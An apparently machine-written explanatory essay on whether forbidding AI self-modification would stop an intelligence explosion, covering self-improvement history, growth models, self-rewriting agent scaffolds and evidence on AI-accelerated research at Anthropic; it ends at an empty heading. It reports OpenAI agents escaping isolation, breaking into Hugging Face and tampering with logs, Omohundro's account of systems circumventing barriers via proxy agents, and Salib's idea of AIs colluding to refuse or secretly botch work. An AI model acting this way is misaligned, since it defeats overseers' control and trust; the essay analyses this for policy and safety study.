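# Would forbidding AI from modifying its own code prevent an intelligence explosion?

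## The proposal and the picture of AI behind it

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. One might result from recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Researchers disagree about whether such a loop would keep accelerating or slow down. Those who fear it worry mostly about its speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns that AI capabilities would probably outpace safety research and society's ability to respond, and that a single AI with bad aims could corrupt every later system.

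People who first hear about an intelligence explosion often picture a program rewriting itself, so they propose forbidding AI systems to change their own code. A system that cannot edit itself cannot make itself smarter that way, and so cannot use the added intelligence to make further edits. The proposal is appealing because it looks like a rule that engineers could define and inspectors could check. It also seems to sacrifice little usefulness, since a chatbot can be useful without changing its own software.

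The question came up in 2010 on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. A long, sceptical thread, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, challenged the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that warned of runaway AI. One commenter asked, "Why not build into the architecture the impossibility of rewriting its own code"? People could then prove the software safe and switch it on. When they wanted something more powerful, they could ask the AI to design a successor, then check the design and prove it safe themselves before switching it on. The commenter saw no need for a sudden takeoff that nobody wanted, and asked what they were missing.

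That version is more careful than the everyday one. The commenter expected the AI to design its own replacement and relied on people to inspect each design before anyone ran it. Most of the safety comes from that inspection. The restriction on self-modification only ensures that the code doesn't change between inspections. Several people replied that a clever enough system would get around the restriction or build another AI elsewhere.

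In a different exchange on the forum, a commenter recommended "a century or so" of AIs that cannot modify themselves, or at least a core of code that no AI could alter. This immediately raised the difficulty that, under a loose enough definition, making a promise or learning a fact counts as self-modification, because both change later behavior.

### Three premises

Laid out in steps, the case for the ban is short:

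1. An intelligence explosion needs AI that improves AI.
2. AI improves AI by editing its own code.
3. People can identify such editing and forbid it.

If all three hold, an effective ban prevents the explosion. The logic is fine, so any fault must lie in a premise.

Hardly anyone disputes that an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI, since this follows almost directly from the definition. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib observes that self-improvement "looms large" in the foundational accounts of AI risk, but he doubts that AI systems would have the incentive to improve themselves. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Neither disputes that an explosion would require self-improvement.

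AI can also improve suddenly without a loop in which AI improves AI. In about two years, programs for the board game Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far above any human, because people improved and simplified the design. A ban on AI improving AI would not prevent a jump like that, but such a jump is not an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, because AI did not drive it.

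Critics of the ban therefore dispute the other two claims. Some argue that AI can improve AI without any system editing itself. Others argue that self-editing is hard to identify or hard to stop. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for example, argued that a system with goals has reason to work around whatever keeps it from improving.

### From better machines to self-rewriting programs

Researchers have hoped to build machines that improve themselves since the field began. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) notes that self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, and that Alan Turing had proposed a "child machine" that people would teach as they teach a human child. Hall also records half a century of failed attempts to build a system that learns and improves indefinitely. Critics called the belief that anyone could build one the "bootstrap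 fallacy."

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord reads this as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

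Good's argument depends on a machine being good at design and on somebody building what it designs. The machine doesn't have to modify itself. The argument would hold just as well if the machine printed blueprints for human engineers to build.

The idea of a self-rewriting program became prominent in 2001 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whom Ord credits with the term "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky's version centred on a "seed AI", which the LessWrong wiki describes as a system designed specifically to gain intelligence through recursive self-improvement. Writing in 2008, he had in mind a program that rewrites its own source code in memory while it runs, so that the same program does the thinking and improves how it thinks. Such a program might, for instance, detect that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it.

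In an online debate in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually. Yudkowsky thought progress would be gradual only if returns diminished at just the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky notes that a processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. In powers of ten, that gap is narrow, and he adds that his argument works as well for a takeoff lasting two years as for one lasting a week. He describes a bad outcome, in which an AI improves itself haphazardly and its values drift until it is clever enough to freeze them, and a good one, in which its builders have found techniques strong enough to keep its values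 intact through a billion self-modifications in a row.

A billion edits in a row makes sense for a program that can read its own code, see what each part does and change it on the spot, but much less sense if every improvement takes weeks of computation in a data centre. The wiki's account lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves, because nobody built them with that aim. This looks important in hindsight, since the industry went on to build neural networks.

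### How "recursive self-improvement" changed its meaning

The meaning of RSI has changed with the technology. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. He even includes loops whose gains soon fade. AI companies now use the term in roughly the same way when they talk about having AI systems build their successors.

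In 2025, some writers on AI risk objected to the wider usage for reasons that bear directly on the proposed ban. They argued that an AI that automates research does what human researchers do, which is to curate data, tune settings and build better practice tasks. It has no special insight into its own workings, so it may recognise that its working memory is inadequate without knowing how to enlarge it. The loop is therefore slower than the one Yudkowsky described, and it can go wrong in more ordinary ways, for example if a new model learns to cheat on practice tasks designed by a less capable predecessor.

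The two processes also pose different risks to human control. A system that understood itself well enough to rewrite itself might also understand how it encodes its own preferences, and could carry them over intact. An automated researcher lacks that advantage and faces the same problem with its successor that human developers face with it, so the goals of each generation may drift further from the original. But people can more easily monitor research that one system performs on another than changes inside a single running system.

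The slower process did not reassure the objectors, who still expected automated research to speed up AI development substantially. They also thought the older kind of self-improvement might still come through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. With good enough tools, an AI could inspect millions of tiny circuits in its own network and adjust them one by one. One sceptic replied that progress currently comes from more computing power, research and experiments, that editing a model's insides by hand yields little, and that nobody had given a reason to expect this to change.

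Self-modification means a running AI system changing its own code, weights or other parts. It might be the fastest and least visible way for AI to improve, so there is a case for forbidding it. But it is not how developers get better models now.

### What a present-day model is made of

A modern language model's abilities are mostly not in a program that somebody wrote and the model could rewrite, although the phrase "its own code" suggests they are. One part of the model is a program, but it is fairly small, and hobbyists have written working versions in under a thousand lines. It takes in text, does a long series of multiplications and additions, and puts out text. It contains no instructions for translating French or finding a bug.

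Those abilities lie in the weights, the numbers the program multiplies by. A large model can have a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Nobody can read them the way people read source code.

A training run is the computation that produces the weights from data and feedback. The weights usually start as random numbers. A separate training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, the program scores whole answers, for instance by whether code passes its tests, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. At the end, the developer saves the weights to a file.

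After release, that file normally doesn't change. A model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but only because the earlier text remains in its input. Any longer-lasting memory comes from the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold lets an AI agent search the web, run programs and consult notes from last week.

So the system that the proposal would forbid to rewrite itself already, in normal use, leaves its program and its weights alone.

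Suppose a regulator turned that habit into a strict rule. A developer that has released a model, Model 1, must now write-protect the model's program and weights. An inspector records a digital fingerprint of both files, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered them. Customers notice no difference, because answering questions never involved writing to those files.

The developer's research staff notice no difference either. They ask Model 1 to speed up the training program for Model 2. They also have it write thousands of practice problems with answers that a computer can check, run small experiments overnight and report in the morning on which ones worked. Then they start a training run, and the results go into a new file. If they want to start from Model 1's weights instead of random numbers, they copy the old file and train the copy. If Model 2 turns out to be the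 better AI researcher, it takes over the same work for Model 3. When the inspector comes back and checks Model 1, the fingerprints match because its file hasn't changed.

Model 2 is a successor system, a new model separate from the one that helped build it. The loop in Good's argument has completed one cycle without any system editing itself. The rule would forbid a model from continuing to adjust its own weights while in use, but it would not cover the training program, which belongs to the developer and is not part of the released model.

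### Two different bans

A regulator who learned of this could respond by widening the rule, but that would be a different proposal. A narrow ban forbids a system from editing itself, while a broad ban forbids or limits using AI to do AI research, whichever system the research is meant to improve. People easily switch between the two because "ban recursive self-improvement" can mean either.

The distinction matters because the standard objection to the narrow ban is that an AI could help build another AI instead of modifying itself. The broad ban restricts exactly that, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The difficulty with the broad ban is that legislators have to decide what counts as AI research, and how much help from an AI is too much when engineers already use it to write ordinary software.

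A broad limit can also be partial. Ord mentions close monitoring, required meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular approaches. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, described a simpler limit in a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026). Howard opposes slowing AI down, but he argued that a leading lab that wants a slowdown should make sure its own organisation cannot use its best model for frontier AI research. The frontier would then not advance, he said. In the example above, Howard's rule would take Model 1 away from the research staff but would not protect its files.

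## How AI can improve without any system editing itself

In the example above, Model 1's files never change, but its successors get better. AI can contribute to this improvement in three ways: by helping with new training runs, by improving the software around fixed weights, and by designing most of a successor system. A narrow ban affects only the second of these, and only when an AI rewrites its own software.

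### Help with new training runs

A training run needs a training program, data and a way to score answers, and an existing model can help with all three. Ord mentions that researchers used AI in 2016 to find better methods of adjusting a network's weights, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which makes up most of the computation in training.

AI developers increasingly need models to help supply training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have turned to training models on the models' own attempts at problems, which a program can check. Where no automatic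 checker exists, another model can grade the answers. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it plausible that today's models are already improving the training data of the next ones.

The result is a new file of weights, as with Model 2, so a narrow ban doesn't apply. The case closest to self-modification is a model that learns from its own attempts, because its output affects how its weights change. Even then, the developer's program makes the change. A rule that covered this case would forbid a standard training method, whether or not any AI was doing research.

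### Better scaffolds around fixed weights

Developers can also make an agent more capable by improving its scaffold, without changing the model's weights. A narrow ban would not restrict scaffolds that people write. It would apply to an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, such as the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead.

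The system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. This produces a new agent, which takes a programming test. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which the system picks the next agent to modify, favouring high scorers with few descendants. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, and some of them were ancestors of the best one.

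After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. These gains came from mundane changes. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The improved scaffold also worked with a newer model that had not been used to develop it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the improved one.

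A narrow ban would make a difference here. As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent never changed and did all the rewriting of other agents. That version, which would comply with the ban, made progress early on, but its gains soon tapered off. But the parent agents in the full version also remain unaltered in the archive, so a developer could argue that nothing there edits itself either.

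The weights stayed frozen throughout, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve. They did not have the system rewrite its own training script, leaving that to future work. Ord likewise expects that an agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would find some improvements and then run out.

Researchers have kept working on systems of this kind. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while working on a task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns from several of its attempts at once, or from how an agent of a different lineage handled the same task. A narrow ban would restrict this research most, but training runs would still produce better weights.

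### Successors that AI designs

When AI only helps with a training run, people still decide what to try, but they could also let AI choose the experiments, interpret the results and design the successor. Only a broad ban would cover this process, which uses research labour and computing power to produce a new model, perhaps with a structure quite unlike its predecessor's.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. These computers can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day, and the estimate puts a researcher's daily work at about 500,000 tokens. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run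 than today's systems.

A feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI can continue with people involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including its staff, computers and testing procedures. Acceleration depends on how much of each gain in AI's research ability reaches the next model. Several companies that learn from one another might sustain acceleration together even if none could alone.

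AI can also improve without any help from AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of AI software threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power about elevenfold each year, a figure they round down to ten. Even if AI software didn't improve, better hardware and higher spending would still give nearly a fourfold increase each year. People can use that increase to train larger models. Like the jump in Go programs, this wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, but neither ban would stop it.

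### The feedback loop as a formula

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it advances, and several analyses of AI progress adapt it:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and falls below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The constant k accounts for all other factors.

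Under full automation, doubling software efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research labour (L) grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows because each advance adds too little labour to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

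Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5 and A takes 12 months to double the first time. Every case starts at 12 months so that the trends are easy to compare. In practice, full automation would probably shorten the first doubling too, because it would add so much labour at once.

| Research labour | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5) | 12 months | 10.1 months | 8.5 months |
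| Fully automated, λ = 0.25 (r = 0.5) | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months |
| Held fixed | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |

The bottom row shows roughly what a broad ban would do if the number of human researchers doesn't grow. If λ is 0.75, companies would need about 59% more researchers for each doubling of A to keep the pace at 12 months.

The equation has no term for whether a system edits itself. An automated researcher adds to L whether it works on its own code or on a successor's. A narrow ban could slow progress only by reducing research productivity (k) or the amount of labour (L).

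### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate r from past progress in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Working with the research group Epoch AI, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with gains in software efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

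Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the pace of progress increases tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes full automation, a constant r, and no other bottleneck.

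That value of λ looks suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work, and Ord doesn't let λ exceed 1. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from something else, most obviously computing power, which grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that this growth could make estimates of r too high. Other errors could make them too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements in scaffolds and in the later stages of training.

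Ho and Whitfill question the equation itself, which economists built for economies where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, not by orders of magnitude. It implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, but some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run.

### What could slow the loop

Computing power looks like the most serious obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments account for two-thirds of research productivity, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the supply of chips stays fixed, the effective value of r falls by two-thirds. Its range drops from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, which is too low to sustain the loop.

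Whether the correction should be that large depends on how far labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers already make some successful predictions from very small experiments.

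Data could also run short, though less so in AI research than in other fields. An agent can change a training program and soon measure the effect, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

Tasks that resist automation could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an intelligence explosion can still happen if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will resist automation.

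A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Developers can shorten the wait by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much time either method can save.

This last obstacle is central to Ord's analysis. If the top row of the table continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years, and A would become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He objects that improvements arrive in steps, each of which takes a "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop. If that time can't fall below, say, a month, only finitely many steps fit into six years, and finitely many finite gains can't make A infinite.

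Progress could still accelerate dramatically. Ord sketches a path on which research starts at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into rapid exponential growth once generations can get no shorter, and finally levels off. His dispute is with the infinite spike in some models. (His paper also uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. The top row's r is 1.25 by that definition, but the threshold is still 1.)

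Burtsev derives a similar limit using a number, R, like the reproduction number in epidemiology. If each small gain in research ability leads to a gain R times as large in the next generation, gains cannot multiply by more than R per development cycle, however much research capacity is added. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher R.

Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, while improving the main stage of training takes months and developing the next chip-making technology takes decades. A ban on self-editing would remove some of the fastest loops, but Ord expects those to run out of improvements quickly anyway, so the ban would probably slow the larger loop somewhat but not stop it.

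### Does it matter what the AI wants?

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system with a goal has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. He expected that if its builders hid its machine code, the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it could build "proxy agents" to do the forbidden computations, or add an interpreted layer, a second program that runs on top of the first and that the system can rewrite while the first stays the same. A modern agent's scaffold already works somewhat like that layer. Omohundro considered it hopeless to block every path to self-improvement and preferred to make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

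In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib starts from the same picture of goal-seeking systems and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A more capable AI with different goals threatens its weaker creator, just as it threatens people. Giving the new AI its creator's goal doesn't remove the danger. For example, two systems that each get credit only for the paper clips they make themselves will compete for metal.

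Even a system trained toward a shared goal may not adopt it, because it can learn to value something that merely accompanied success in training. In one experiment, a program trained to open chests with scarce keys kept collecting keys even when it had far more than it could use. An AI that edits its own code faces the same risk, since the altered version may not value what the original did. Salib thinks AI systems will recognise this danger before they can solve it, so they will hold back and progress will pause near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

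But companies, not AI systems, decide whether to train the next model. Omohundro had to explain why a system would bother to get around a restriction. Here, developers supply the motive when they ask for a faster training program or better practice problems, and a model with no interest in its own future can do that work.

Salib's argument matters in this setting only if models refuse the work or secretly do it badly. He suggests that AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement, which might slow a company down. But the company would more likely see the refusal as a defect and train it away or use another model. Salib also concedes that people could build superintelligent AI without AI's help.

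Motives would matter more if companies obeyed a ban but their models did not. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Omohundro's prediction that capable systems would treat barriers as problems to solve looks much less speculative after this incident. It is weaker evidence for his claim that such systems would try to improve themselves, since the agents were after private information, not better code or weights.

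## What AI-assisted AI research has shown

The estimates of r come from years when people did almost all AI research. Since 2025, AI companies have been able to observe the feedback loop more directly, because their own models now do much of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released the most data. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how its staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to running agents that edit whole files, execute code and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage on its timeline, in which Claude trains its own successor, is dated "20XX?".

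### Who writes the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code and not their quality. One guess, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Thomas Kwa arrives at a higher number in *Notes*, the blog of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold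 rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done.

Researchers' own estimates are higher still. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that spring, as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

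The quality of AI-written code is also in doubt. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's figure avoids this problem because it counts only code that Anthropic accepted. But people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

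### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52x figure as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Training code that experts have already tuned presumably leaves much less. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all the models start from the same code.

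In a more open-ended project, also from April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power.

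The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This makes it weaker evidence about the loop, which depends on discoveries that still work in the next large model.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

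This selection favors the models, since every one of those human choices had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% in five months is more informative, though the judge was a Claude model.

### How much of the work Claude leads

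In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The share had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, although Chan and colleagues date the rise from March.

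"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Epoch AI's scale has a higher level for work that AI does with no human involvement, but none of the work Anthropic measured reached it. In more than 90% of the work, Claude was at least a collaborator.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. One Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and another rated the level of automation. By IT之家's account, then, Claude models graded Claude's own contribution. The figures also measure AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and a few human decisions about what to pursue may matter more than thousands of routine tasks.

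People look at very little of this activity directly. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

Other companies have disclosed less. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", with agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reported similar use in coding, technical design and generating research ideas. These statements show that the practice is widespread, but not how much it speeds up the work. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

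### METR's assessments

In May 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied on a survey of employees. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said the argument failed to consider that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

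In the public version of its next risk report, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

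By then METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

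METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. This estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

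When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling is an artefact. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

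Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had faulted Anthropic in May for weak public evidence, and by November it had seen stronger evidence that it couldn't publish.

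### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. At the time, Anthropic's best model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes almost all of the faster period. But another change in training methods could speed up progress again.

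METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of it to the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

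His argument is plausible, but the split depends partly on how indirect effects are counted. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI gave it more experiments worth running, then AI indirectly caused some of that growth too.

A related dispute concerns how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. The fourfold gain from the March poll is roughly consistent with METR's doubled pace under Redwood's guess, but far from consistent with it under Anthropic's estimate.

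A doubled pace could be a one-off gain from better tools or the start of a compounding loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends mostly on that condition. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on r and the frictions described earlier, and a year of faster benchmark gains is not enough evidence to tell. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

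### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

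Most of them described a similar path, on which coding assistants gradually become autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The group split over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if crossed. Almost all favoured more transparency.

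Transparency matters more if the strongest research models stay inside companies. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected companies to keep the models most often reasoned that a release would help competitors.

The numbers describe these 25 people better than they describe AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement or attended workshops on related topics. They invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven accepted. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

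### From self-editing to AI research

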